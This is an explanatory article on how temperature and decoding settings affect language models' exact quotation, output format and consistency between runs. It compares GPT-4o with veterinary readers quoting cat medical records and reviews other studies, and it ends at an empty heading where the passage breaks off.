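Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it removes the risk of sampling a wrong token that is nearly as probable, or one of the many unlikely ones. It still fails whenever the most probable token is wrong, as happened with Claude Haiku 4.5's code fences.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. The correct token was the most probable one at 49 of the 50 positions and the second most probable at the other, so greedy decoding never reproduced the passage exactly. Sampling at T = 1 from the 40 most probable tokens did so with a probability of 16.2%. The model was recalling this text from training, but the same arithmetic applies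 when it copies from a prompt.

Raising the temperature helps only a little when the wrong token is the most likely one. If there are only two candidates and the wrong token leads by 60% to 40%, the right token's chance approaches 50% as the temperature rises but never exceeds it. If the lead is 99% to 1%, the right token reaches only 9% at T = 2. A higher temperature also makes errors more likely at other positions in the passage. Suppose a 100-token quote has one position where the wrong token leads by 60% to 40%, and long tails of unlikely tokens at every other position. The chance of an exact copy is zero with greedy decoding, 31% at T = 0.5, 36% at T = 1 and almost zero again at T = 1.5.

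T = 1 is still not a good default for quotations, because the correct token is already the most likely one at most positions. When Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages in a single attempt. Sampling needed about 17 attempts per passage to give the same share at least a 50% chance of appearing once.

High confidence can also contribute to copying errors. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a common kind of transformer confidently copies some endless string of zeros and ones cut off at any length, then at great enough lengths it copies some other string wrongly under greedy decoding. They illustrated this by asking Gemma 3 4B to copy a string of zeros and then the same string with a one at the end. As the strings grew longer, the model's predictions for the two became more alike, and its chance of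 copying the one at the end collapsed. The result is more relevant to long codes and tables of similar values than to ordinary prose.

### Why outputs still vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, and an exact tie between two tokens needn't change that. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the temperature formula approaches an even split between tied tokens as T nears 0, but greedy software typically picks the tied token with the lowest vocabulary ID. When the output does vary, the cause is small changes in the logits.

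Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model computes its logits through a very large number of additions. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how it divides up the additions and therefore their order. The same prompt can thus produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead, but it can change which of two almost level tokens ranks higher. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes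 variation at temperature 0 in SGLang, a program for running models, to changing batches and to the program's reuse of earlier calculations.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but if the task had been to copy a source that said "Queens", the eight would have been misquotations.

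Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how common such differences are. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
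|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Choosing a humorous edit of a name | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| College maths | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The answers were much more stable than the wording around them, and longer outputs tended to vary more. When a model is told to choose from a list, variation in wording may do no harm, although Atil and colleagues warn that changes in format can break a program that reads the output. In a verbatim quote, any change to the quoted words is an error. Copying errors cluster where two tokens are almost equally likely, so a quote at temperature 0 could be exact in one run and inexact in the next.

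This variation can be removed. Atil and colleagues got identical outputs from Llama 3 8B by running it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this method took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 replies, while the standard software took 26. Removing the variation does not make outputs more accurate, so if a wrong token has the highest probability, every run will contain the same error.

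## Did GPT-4o or people follow the same instructions better?

At temperature 0, GPT-4o followed the quoting instructions in 97.4% of its answers, compared with 96.7% for five people. GPT-4o's rate fell to 95.2% at temperature 0.5 and 90.5% at temperature 1. These figures come from the cat study by Wulcan and colleagues, a 2024 preprint that a veterinary journal published in January 2025, so they describe a model that is now more than two years old. GPT-4o's small lead at temperature 0 depends on how strictly one compares the quotes, but its decline by temperature 1 is clear.

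### The task

The 250 records came from cats' visits to the veterinary hospital of the University of California, Davis, between 1991 and 2023. Each gave the admission date, the reason for the visit and the cat's recent history, in anything from 3 to 1,262 words. For every record, GPT-4o and the people had to answer whether it mentioned six signs of chronic bowel disease: decreased appetite, vomiting, weight loss, diarrhea, constipation and excessive hunger. They also had to quote the text behind each decision, under four rules:

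- Give only copy-pasted text.
- Put each passage in quotation marks.
- Separate passages with white space.
- Don't shorten the text with ellipses.

For the invented record with two visits, a compliant answer on vomiting could quote two passages like this:

```
"vomiting daily" "no vomiting, eating well"
```

The people typed or pasted their answers into an online survey. GPT-4o received the same instructions plus one more, to return everything in JSON. Taken literally, this made its quoting task harder, because the quotation marks around each passage then need backslashes:

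```
{"vomiting": true, "evidence": "\"vomiting daily\" \"no vomiting, eating well\""}
```

Five people each answered all 1,500 questions once, and GPT-4o answered them five times at each temperature, giving 7,500 answers from the people and 7,500 from the model at each temperature. The people were two veterinary students and three veterinarians according to Wulcan and colleagues' published article, but three students and two veterinarians according to the preprint. Nobody saw anyone else's answers or the model's.

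The researchers had developed the instructions on ten other records, which they call the tuning set. They went through at least eight versions, looking at answers from both people and GPT-4o. Most changes were to the true-or-false questions, and the quoting rules changed little.

They also used the tuning set to choose the temperatures. At T = 1.5 and T = 2, GPT-4o often produced invalid JSON, or failed completely because its output contained invalid character codes, so they limited the main test to temperatures up to 1. Ten records are enough to show that serious failures occur above that limit, but too few to estimate how often.

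### The counts

The table shows how many of the 7,500 answers complied with each instruction.

| Instruction | GPT-4o, T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 0.5 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting rules | 7,302 (97.4%) | 7,142 (95.2%) | 6,785 (90.5%) | 7,255 (96.7%) |
| Valid JSON | 7,494 (99.9%) | 7,500 (100%) | 7,452 (99.4%) | Not required |
| Only "true" or "false" | 7,499 (99.99%) | 7,500 (100%) | 7,498 (99.97%) | Not scored |

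When the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's quoting failures rose from 198 to 715, its JSON failures from 6 to 48 and its forbidden answers from 1 to 2. Quoting added the most failures and one-word answers the fewest, which is the order we would expect from the arithmetic of sampling.

The JSON figures rest on very few failures. The two failure counts, 6 and 48, are both multiples of six, so GPT-4o probably answered all six questions about a record in a single output. If so, one output out of 1,250 was invalid at temperature 0, none at T = 0.5 and eight at T = 1. The perfect score at T = 0.5 is not evidence that a little randomness helps. Wulcan and colleagues repaired the invalid outputs by hand, so the answers in them still count in the other two rows.

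### Different kinds of misquotation

A script compared every quote with its record. The researchers then read each mismatch from the people and from GPT-4o at temperature 0, and sorted it by type.

| Type of mismatch | GPT-4o, T = 0 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks, capitals, punctuation or spacing | 113 | 209 |
| Shortened text | 56 | 8 |
| Paraphrased text | 19 | 0 |
| Question or field name included in the quote | 10 | 27 |
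| Total | 198 | 244 |

Most of the people's errors were in punctuation or spacing. GPT-4o made about half as many of those errors, but it shortened or reworded the record 75 times, compared with 8 times for the people. The people's errors add up to 244, one short of their 245 failures.

The ranking therefore depends on which errors one counts:

| Errors counted as failures | GPT-4o, T = 0 | People |
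|---|---|---|
| All | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| All except quotation marks, capitals, punctuation and spacing | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Only shortened or paraphrased text | 99.0% | 99.9% |

GPT-4o did better than people only under the strictest rule, which suits software that searches for the identical string. The last row matters more to someone who reads the quotes to check a diagnosis. In that row, GPT-4o failed about nine times as often as people did.

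Copying tools probably explain much of this pattern. The instructions told people to copy and paste, which doesn't correct spelling or drop words, though a person can still forget a quotation mark or select one character too many. GPT-4o had no clipboard, so it had to generate each passage token by token and could tidy the text at any step. The comparison is realistic, since a person doing this job would use a clipboard, but it shows little about how accurately people copy text unaided.

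None of these mismatches was an invented quote. Only one of GPT-4o's altered the meaning of the record, the "occasional diarrhea" described earlier.

The researchers didn't sort the mismatches at higher temperatures by type, so the 517 additional failures at temperature 1 could be missing commas, changed words or invented sentences. The mix may well have changed from temperature 0, but if it had stayed the same, about 270 of the 715 failures would involve shortened or paraphrased text. The finding that GPT-4o invented no quotes applies only to temperature 0.

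The punctuation counts are also uncertain. UC Davis' *LLM vet records*, the study's public code collection, lists a spreadsheet of hand-corrected quotation marks and spaces between quotes, for both people and GPT-4o. If the script checked the corrected text, the original answers contained more punctuation slips than the table shows. This would matter most for the strictest rule, where people did worse than GPT-4o because of those slips.

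### Answers without a quote

If a record never mentions constipation, there is nothing to quote about it, and such cases were common. The five people's majority answer was "true" for only 187 of the 1,500 questions (12.5%). A "false" answer can still come with a quote, such as "no diarrhea", but several of the people's "false" answers had none.

The compliance check seems to have passed these answers. All 198 of GPT-4o's failures at temperature 0, and all but one of the people's failures, fall into the four types of mismatch, none of which is a missing quote. Wulcan and colleagues don't state this rule in the preprint or its supplement, so it is an inference from the totals.

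If it is right, the published rates are shares of all answers, and the error rate among answers that contained a quote was higher. The size of the difference depends on how many answers contained a quote. The next table shows the published compliance rate alongside recalculated rates for two invented cases.

| Share of answers with a quote | GPT-4o, T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 0.5 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | People |
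|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as published) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 80.9% | 93.5% |
| 25% | 89.4% | 80.9% | 61.9% | 86.9% |

If a quarter of GPT-4o's answers at T = 1 contained quotes, more than a third of those answers would break a rule. A researcher who plans to search the records for the quotes should expect a compliance rate closer to those in the lower rows than to the published 90.5%.

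The table is based on the assumption that GPT-4o and the people quoted equally often. If GPT-4o had attached quotes to fewer than about 81% as many answers as the people did, its error rate per quoted answer at temperature 0 would be higher than theirs. That seems unlikely, because GPT-4o answered "true" more often than the human majority, and Wulcan and colleagues found that it failed to quote an explicit mention of a sign much less often. Counting only answers with quotes would therefore probably widen its lead under the strict rule. GPT-4o also had more opportunities to shorten or paraphrase quotes, which may explain a little of why it did so more often, but hardly a ninefold difference.

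### Could the differences be chance?

The lead at temperature 0 is 47 answers out of 7,500. Wulcan and colleagues tested differences in classification for statistical significance, but reported no such test for compliance. A standard calculation that treats all answers as independent puts the lead at 2.3 standard errors, just above the conventional threshold of about 2.

The answers aren't independent, though. GPT-4o read the same records five times, so its 198 failures at temperature 0 could come from as few as 40 questions. Answers about the same record may also fail for the same reason, such as odd punctuation in the record. The table applies the design effect described earlier to two extreme cases. In the first, the five answers to a question always pass or fail together, and in the second, all 30 answers about a record do.

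| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard errors if independent | If the 5 answers to a question agree | If all 30 answers about a record agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at T = 0 and people | +0.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o at T = 0.5 and people | −1.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o at T = 1 and people | −6.3 | 15.8 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o at T = 1 and T = 0 | −6.9 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

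Even a slight correlation among the 30 answers about a record, just over 0.01, brings the lead at temperature 0 below the threshold. The fall from temperature 0 to temperature 1 stays above the threshold even in the most extreme case. The result at temperature 0.5 is less sensitive to correlation than the lead but more sensitive than the fall. It probably reflects a real difference from these five people, because the answers are unlikely to be as strongly correlated as the last column assumes.

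These figures are approximate. GPT-4o and the people read the same records, so if both struggled with the same ones, the true uncertainty would be somewhat smaller. The bigger problem is that only five people took part. Suppose four of them had broken a quoting rule 20 times each and the fifth, who kept forgetting the quotation marks, had broken it 165 times. The total would still be 245 and the average 96.7%, but four of the five people would have scored 98.7% and beaten GPT-4o. The study can support a conclusion about these five people, but generalizing to others would require many more participants.

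### Accuracy hardly changed

The higher temperatures that worsened the quotes had no significant effect on the true-or-false answers. Across the six signs, GPT-4o at temperature 0 correctly answered "true" in a median of 96.9% of cases where the sign was present and "false" in 97.6% of cases where it was absent. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, had a median of 96% at temperature 0 and 97% at both higher temperatures.

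*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, in which models rated emotions as people from Chile, Mexico and the United States might, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Higher temperatures mainly affected the format and length of the replies, while the ratings stayed largely stable.

Part of this stability in the cat study comes from the scoring. Wulcan and colleagues compared the human majority with GPT-4o's most common answer across five runs, which removes occasional errors. If each run had an independent 10% chance of answering a question wrongly, a majority of the five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. By contrast, the compliance figures count every misquote in every run as a failure. A user who runs GPT-4o once at T = 1 could see slightly lower accuracy than the study reports.

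The agreement between runs shows that individual answers did become less stable. Wulcan and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two respondents would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because most answers were "false". GPT-4o's majority answer at temperature 0 was "true" for 214 of the 1,500 questions. Two respondents who randomly answered "true" that often would agree about 76% of the time. The last column converts each kappa into an approximate number of disagreements between two runs or two people.

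| Pairs compared | Average kappa | Disagreements in 1,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o runs, T = 0 | 0.98 | About 7 |
| GPT-4o runs, T = 0.5 | 0.96 | About 15 |
| GPT-4o runs, T = 1 | 0.93 | About 26 |
| People | 0.80 | About 65 |

Two runs at temperature 1 disagreed more than three times as often as two runs at temperature 0. They still agreed more closely than people did. The lowest kappa for any pair of runs was 0.91, and the highest for any pair of people was 0.88.

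Because the human majority's answer counted as correct, GPT-4o could not score better than the people even where it read a record more carefully. It differed from the majority on 43 questions at temperature 0, and at least one person agreed with it on 35 of these. One record gave a cat's weight as 20.5 lb in November 2000 and 16.5 lb in June 2001, with the later date first. Every run of GPT-4o answered "true" for weight loss, as did two people. The other three people answered "false" and quoted nothing, so the model's answer counted as an error. Only one of the 43 differences involved GPT-4o missing an explicit mention that most of the people had found.

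Many of the other disagreements came from ambiguous wording. For example, one cat was excessively hungry at an earlier visit and "eating less" after treatment. The instructions didn't define "recent", because a fixed cut-off had led GPT-4o to miss intermittent signs in the tuning set. They also told respondents to answer "true" if they were undecided. GPT-4o may have applied that rule more readily than people did, which would fit its errors, since 35 of the 43 were "true" answers to questions that the majority had answered "false".

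### Five runs are not five people

Wulcan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was more reproducible than people. But GPT-4o's kappa compares the model with itself, whereas the human kappa compares five individuals with different training and habits. A like-for-like comparison would test GPT-4o's repeated runs against the same veterinarian rereading the same records some weeks later, or test agreement among the five people against agreement among different models, or at least differently worded prompts.

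Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, tested the assumption that repeated runs can stand in for a group of people. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to read sentences with the word "even" or "only" and then rate a person's ability on a scale from 1 to 5. The model rated each sentence 20 times at T = 1 in each of four layouts of the scale. People gave the "only" sentences an average rating of 4.31, with some spread, while Llama rated them 5 every time.

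In a follow-up on some of the sentences, Llama's ratings barely changed at temperatures from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour attribute this to Llama putting nearly all its probability on one answer. They describe variation between runs as "noise around a single fixed judgment", and variation between people as reflecting real differences in how people interpret a sentence.

The size of the gap depends on the model. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition, measured how much answers to the same question varied at T = 1. GPT-5.2's repeated answers showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered survey questions several times while playing the same described person. After the researchers controlled for the described traits, its answers varied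 only 12% as much as those of real people.

Raising the temperature can add variety, though how much depends on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) collected 100 responses to each cue word from people and from three models, and counted how many different words they gave.

| Source of the 100 responses | Different words at T = 1 | Different words at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
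| Mistral | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The people gave an average of 38.4 different words. Mistral came close at T = 2, but it may vary for different reasons than people do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also found that a higher temperature brought the spread of a model's business decisions closer to that of human decisions, and warned that high settings often led to hallucinations.

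Using temperature this way tends to reduce compliance. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tried to make models' survey answers as varied as those of real populations, and chose T = 0.9 as a compromise, partly to limit invalid responses. Raising GPT-4o's temperature until its runs disagreed as much as the five people did would probably also have produced many more broken quotes, and perhaps broken JSON.

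People have no temperature setting, so none of the three GPT-4o conditions corresponds naturally to the human one. For someone choosing between people and GPT-4o to extract data, the relevant comparison is between people and GPT-4o at its best setting. Wulcan and colleagues recommend a low temperature for this kind of task, so the results at T = 0.5 and T = 1 are useful mainly as a warning about using a higher one.

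### How well people follow instructions elsewhere

The five people broke a quoting rule in 3.3% of their answers. Other studies give some idea of how typical such lapses are, although none measures exactly the same task.

Survey researchers check for inattention with a question that tells participants which answer to choose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) recruited 120 people online to judge whether someone had broken a rule. Of the 118 who finished, three (2.5%) failed the attention check. The researchers also generated 240 sets of 16 answers from each of four models. They discarded 1,056 of GPT-4o's 3,840 answers (27.5%), equivalent to exactly 66 complete sets, for failing the check or not being on the scale. They kept all 3,840 answers from each of the other three models.

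GPT-4o did far worse than people on one set of simple instructions, but in the cat study it gave a permitted answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Attention checks also make people look better at following instructions than they are, because researchers usually remove those who fail before calculating a human baseline. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, collected seven human judgments on each of 1,200 scenarios and used dummy scenarios to filter out inattentive workers. The models received the same instructions, except that they had to write JSON while the people pressed one of three buttons. The buttons prevented people from giving a forbidden answer or making a formatting error. Such a baseline is useful for comparing decisions, but not for comparing how often people and models follow instructions.

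Jing, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FollowEval*, gave people and language models the same 200 short tests, which they had written in Chinese and English. One test was to produce five Ks in a row with no other characters. An answer passed only if it met every requirement. Three people scored 100% under exam conditions, while GPT-4 averaged 77.5% over three runs.

That gap has since closed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 tasks that most people find easy. The tasks form 136 groups of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Four people tried each original task and were right 90.8% of the time. The researchers attributed all 50 of their wrong answers to human error rather than unclear questions.

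Task selection affected both scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, which made the test harder for models. They later removed every task that fewer than three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score from 80.3%. Only 13 of the 136 groups test strict formatting or whether something prohibited is avoided, and many of the others involve counting objects or reading charts. The overall scores therefore don't show whether people or models are better at following format instructions.

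The conditions also differed from those in the cat study. To match what the models could do, Kelly and colleagues prohibited people from using copy and paste, calculators or word counters. Without copy and paste, the five readers in the cat study might well have paraphrased and shortened the records too, and their lead on wording could have shrunk or disappeared.

Models do worse when they must answer correctly every time than when they get a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues counted a group of four tasks as solved only if the model answered every task correctly in all four attempts, and the five best models solved 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. All four people solved the original task in 86 of the 136 groups (63%), but each person tried a task only once, so this result doesn't measure how often one person would solve the same task four times in a row.

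People also miss some broken instructions when they check others' work. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), human judges marked whether models' replies followed each constraint. Their F1 score was 0.92 for followed constraints and 0.74 for broken ones. A script detects a changed comma more reliably than a tired reader does, so a project that relies on exact quotes needs an automatic check, whether the quotes come from a model or a person.

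Checking whether a source supports a claim is a separate problem, and people struggled with it long before language models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) cites an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. That figure isn't comparable to the 3.3% for the five readers, because it covers errors about what the cited work found, while most of the readers' mistakes were in punctuation.

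## Does the temperature effect hold for other models, and can users still set temperature?

Most of the other models researchers have tested kept to their formats almost as well at a temperature of 1 as at 0. Above 1, many models break down, some at much lower temperatures than others. None of these tests checked verbatim quotation, which GPT-4o got worse at in the cat study. Users are also losing the ability to choose a temperature, because several leading models now reject or ignore the setting.

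### Up to a temperature of 1

Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three open models 240 arithmetic problems, such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7, and told them to output only the final number. An output counted as compliant if it contained a number and nothing else. Each model answered every problem once with greedy decoding and four times at each higher temperature, without truncation sampling.

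| Temperature | Qwen2.5-3B | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 58.8% | 0% |
| T = 0.1 | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 100% | 58.9% | 0% |
| T = 1 | 100% | 56.7% | about 1% |

Qwen's perfect record had little to do with its ability to solve the problems, since only about 12% of its answers were correct. Mixtral's drop of 2.1 points is about five of the 240 problems. OLMoE is a base model with no instruction tuning, and it nearly always added an explanation.

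Grover concludes that instruction tuning makes models robust to temperature, but the evidence is weak. OLMoE, the only base model tested, started at zero compliance and couldn't fall further. The conclusion therefore rests on its accuracy, which dropped from 5.8% to 3.8%, or from 14 correct problems to about nine. The results do show that a small instruction-tuned model can follow a format perfectly at T = 1 when the output is only a few tokens long.

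Temperature also made little difference to newer models in a test of factual recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions that sources answer differently. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A judge model counted a reply as complete if it included every version of the answer. The share of complete replies changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in any model.

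A garbled reply would have counted as a failure, and the failure rate never changed by more than 1.4 points, so a temperature of 1 can't have garbled many replies. But the test didn't measure format, and the judge assessed only meaning, so it would have missed small wording changes that make a quote inaccurate.

Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, ran a stricter test that required long JSON outputs. Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B answered survey questions on behalf of people described in the prompt. For a European social survey, the models had to return an ID and 19 numbers for each person, and each request covered either one person or ten. A request passed only if the JSON was readable, every ID and field appeared exactly once and every number was within its permitted range. Every request passed at T = 0.5, and at T = 1 at least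 99.5% passed for each model and request size.

These results are compatible with GPT-4o's decline, which was mostly in its quotes. They match the cat study's results on formats but can't show whether other models' quotes would get worse too.

### Above a temperature of 1

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They asked 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, for "exactly ONE random number" from a stated probability distribution and no other text, using 36 such prompts and temperatures from 0.5 to 5, without truncation sampling. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of replies that gave a valid number.

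| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.7% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.6% | 84.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 70.0% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.9% | 99.0% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.0% | 62.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 52.7% | 33.5% |

For most of the 12 models, the share of valid numbers fell little up to T = 1.5. At T = 2 the models differed widely. Qwen3-14B still gave a valid number 91.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for Gemma 3 1B, 17.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and 2.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. At T = 3 no model exceeded 30%, and at T = 5 the models gave almost no valid numbers.

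Models that complied well at a low temperature didn't always do so at a higher one. GPT-OSS-20B had the best score in the table at T = 0.5 but lost 22 points by T = 1.5, while Qwen3-1.7B started 15 points lower and lost only two. This fits the odds rule, because at a low temperature a model rarely samples the improbable tokens that cause failures at a higher one. Anyone who plans to use a higher temperature needs to test the model at that temperature.

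A reply can be a valid number and still be wildly implausible. When asked to draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, which nearly always gives a small whole number, GPT-OSS-20B once replied with a number of around 10^31 at T = 1. Baldelli and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced more such extremes in several models. These replies pass the format check, so the validity rates understate how much higher temperatures degrade the answers.

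Longer outputs fail more often, as Robinson's results for Qwen3.8-27B at T = 1.5 show. The second survey in the table, on health, had fewer questions. The last column shows how often a ten-person request would pass if each person's record passed independently, at the same rate as a one-person request.

| Survey | One person | Ten people | Ten people, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes | 91.3% | 51.5% | 40% |
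| Health | 97.3% | 65.4% | 76% |

On one survey Qwen did better than the estimate that assumes independent errors, and on the other it did worse, so errors in different records aren't fully independent. Still, an error rate that looks tolerable for one record became a serious problem when the output contained ten. Of the 291 ten-person requests that failed in the social survey, 110 failed because the reply ran on until it hit the token limit.

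Llama 3.3 70B passed every request in the same experiment, even at T = 1.5. This may not show that the model is robust, because Robinson lists a fixed "grammar" among the settings, so software may have enforced part of the format. At T = 1, 98% to 99% of Llama's ten-person requests passed in the study's main experiment, and all of them passed in the temperature experiment. Enforcement would explain this improvement and would also be compatible with Qwen's failures, because software can keep brackets and field names in place without guaranteeing that a reply finishes.

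Models can also fail to produce very short JSON at high temperatures. *Expressing Social Emotions* required a JSON object with a single rating from 1 to 6. At T = 1, three models that the researchers ran themselves (Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B) gave coherent, well-formed replies. At T = 1.5, these three broke the format so often that the researchers had to discard over 70% of the responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 were still coherent. At T = 2, most models wrote incoherent replies. Phi 4 became wordier as the temperature rose and eventually stopped giving ratings.

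### When a low temperature hurts

When Baldelli and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B for random numbers, it did much worse at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, possibly because the probability of a valid answer is split among many options, while invalid replies tend to start the same way.

Suppose that at T = 1 a model has a 40% chance of starting with an unwanted word such as "Here" and a 6% chance of starting with each of ten valid numbers, so it starts with a valid number 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them, which gives 0.16 for the unwanted word and 0.0036 for each number, or 0.036 for all ten. The chance of a valid start falls to 0.036 / 0.196, or 18%. With greedy decoding the chance is zero, because the model always picks the most probable token, which is "Here".

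This problem is less likely with quotes, where usually only one next token is right, than with requests that have many acceptable answers, such as "name any city in one word".

Training can remove much of the weakness. After Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on requests for random numbers, it gave valid numbers more than 82% of the time at T = 1, even for kinds of distribution not in its training data.

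### What separates robust models from fragile ones

A model's family doesn't reliably predict how it handles high temperature. Several Qwen3 models reliably gave a bare number at T = 1.5, but Qwen3 32B was among the models that failed badly at writing a one-field JSON object at that temperature. Llama 3.2 3B lost most of its valid numbers by T = 1.5, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B lost no survey answers, though software may have helped.

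Output length is the best-supported explanation, because Robinson varied it while keeping the model, the temperature and the described people the same. It may also partly explain why the Qwen3 results differ. Baldelli and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning, so the model wrote only a few tokens. If the emotion study left reasoning on, Qwen3 32B would have written a long passage before its JSON and had many more chances to make an error.

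Truncation sampling also makes temperatures hard to compare between studies. Robinson sampled from the entire vocabulary, as did Baldelli and colleagues. Pan and colleagues describe settings that restrict the Qwen models to the 20 most probable tokens and Gemma 4 to the top 64, with a further top-p limit of 0.95. T = 1 is milder with those limits than without them. GPT-OSS-120B had no such limits and still changed little between temperatures 0 and 1, so truncation can't be the only reason for the stable results.

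Instruction tuning probably matters too, since raising the temperature can't reduce compliance much in a model that doesn't follow the format at T = 0. But instruction tuning can't explain the differences above T = 1, because all the models compared there had it.

The most useful missing experiment on verbatim quotes would have several models copy passages of different lengths at several temperatures, with the same truncation settings throughout. Results for bare numbers are a poor substitute, because a model that samples 7 instead of 4 has still given a valid number, but changing "2x" to "twice" makes a quote inaccurate.

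### The trade-off in simulated surveys

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents may want to raise the temperature to get more varied answers, but doing so also makes more of the answers unusable.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* measured both effects with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, asking each question 500 times. It compared two ways of imitating a social group. One prompted Microsoft's Phi-3 to answer as a member of the group. The other used OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. The distance in the table runs from 0, when the model's answers have the same distribution as real respondents' answers, to 1.

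| Measure | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real answers, Phi-3 | 0.235 | 0.224 | 0.213 |
| Distance from real answers, OpinionGPT | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.192 |
| Variance of answers, Phi-3 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Variance of answers, OpinionGPT | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.112 |

Both measures improved all the way up to T = 1, but invalid responses also increased markedly with temperature, especially from OpinionGPT, hence the compromise of 0.9. At that temperature, 5.1% to 6.2% of Phi-3's responses and 5.5% to 14.4% of OpinionGPT's were invalid, depending on the group. Among real respondents, 0.1% to 2.8% of answers were missing. Questions that required a number had the highest share of invalid responses, more than 10% for every simulated group.

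Discarding invalid answers can bias the result. Suppose 100 simulated people would split 60 to 40 between "yes" and "no", but ten of those who would say "no" write an essay instead. Among the 90 usable answers, "yes" now has 67% instead of 60%.

Robinson's health survey shows how discarded answers can make a high temperature look better than it is. The study compared correlations between simulated answers, such as the link between body weight and time spent sitting, with those in real data. When Qwen3.8-27B simulated ten people per request, its average error fell from 0.418 at T = 1 to 0.236 at T = 1.5. But more than a third of the requests failed at T = 1.5, and Robinson warns that a lower error among the remaining answers doesn't establish that the simulation improved. The error for Llama 3.3 70B, which lost no answers, barely changed (0.532 at T = 1 and 0.521 at T = 1.5). The losses were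 also uneven, and in one run of the social survey, one of the 20 countries had nobody left whose answers were valid under every condition.

Raising the temperature can also make a model's answers more varied without making them more realistic. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Qwen3 32B initially gave nearly the same ratings every time when it played a white American. Raising its temperature to 1 spread the ratings over much more of the six-point scale, but its score for reproducing the patterns found in real people fell from 4 to 1, on a scale from −9 to 9.

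### Models that no longer accept the setting

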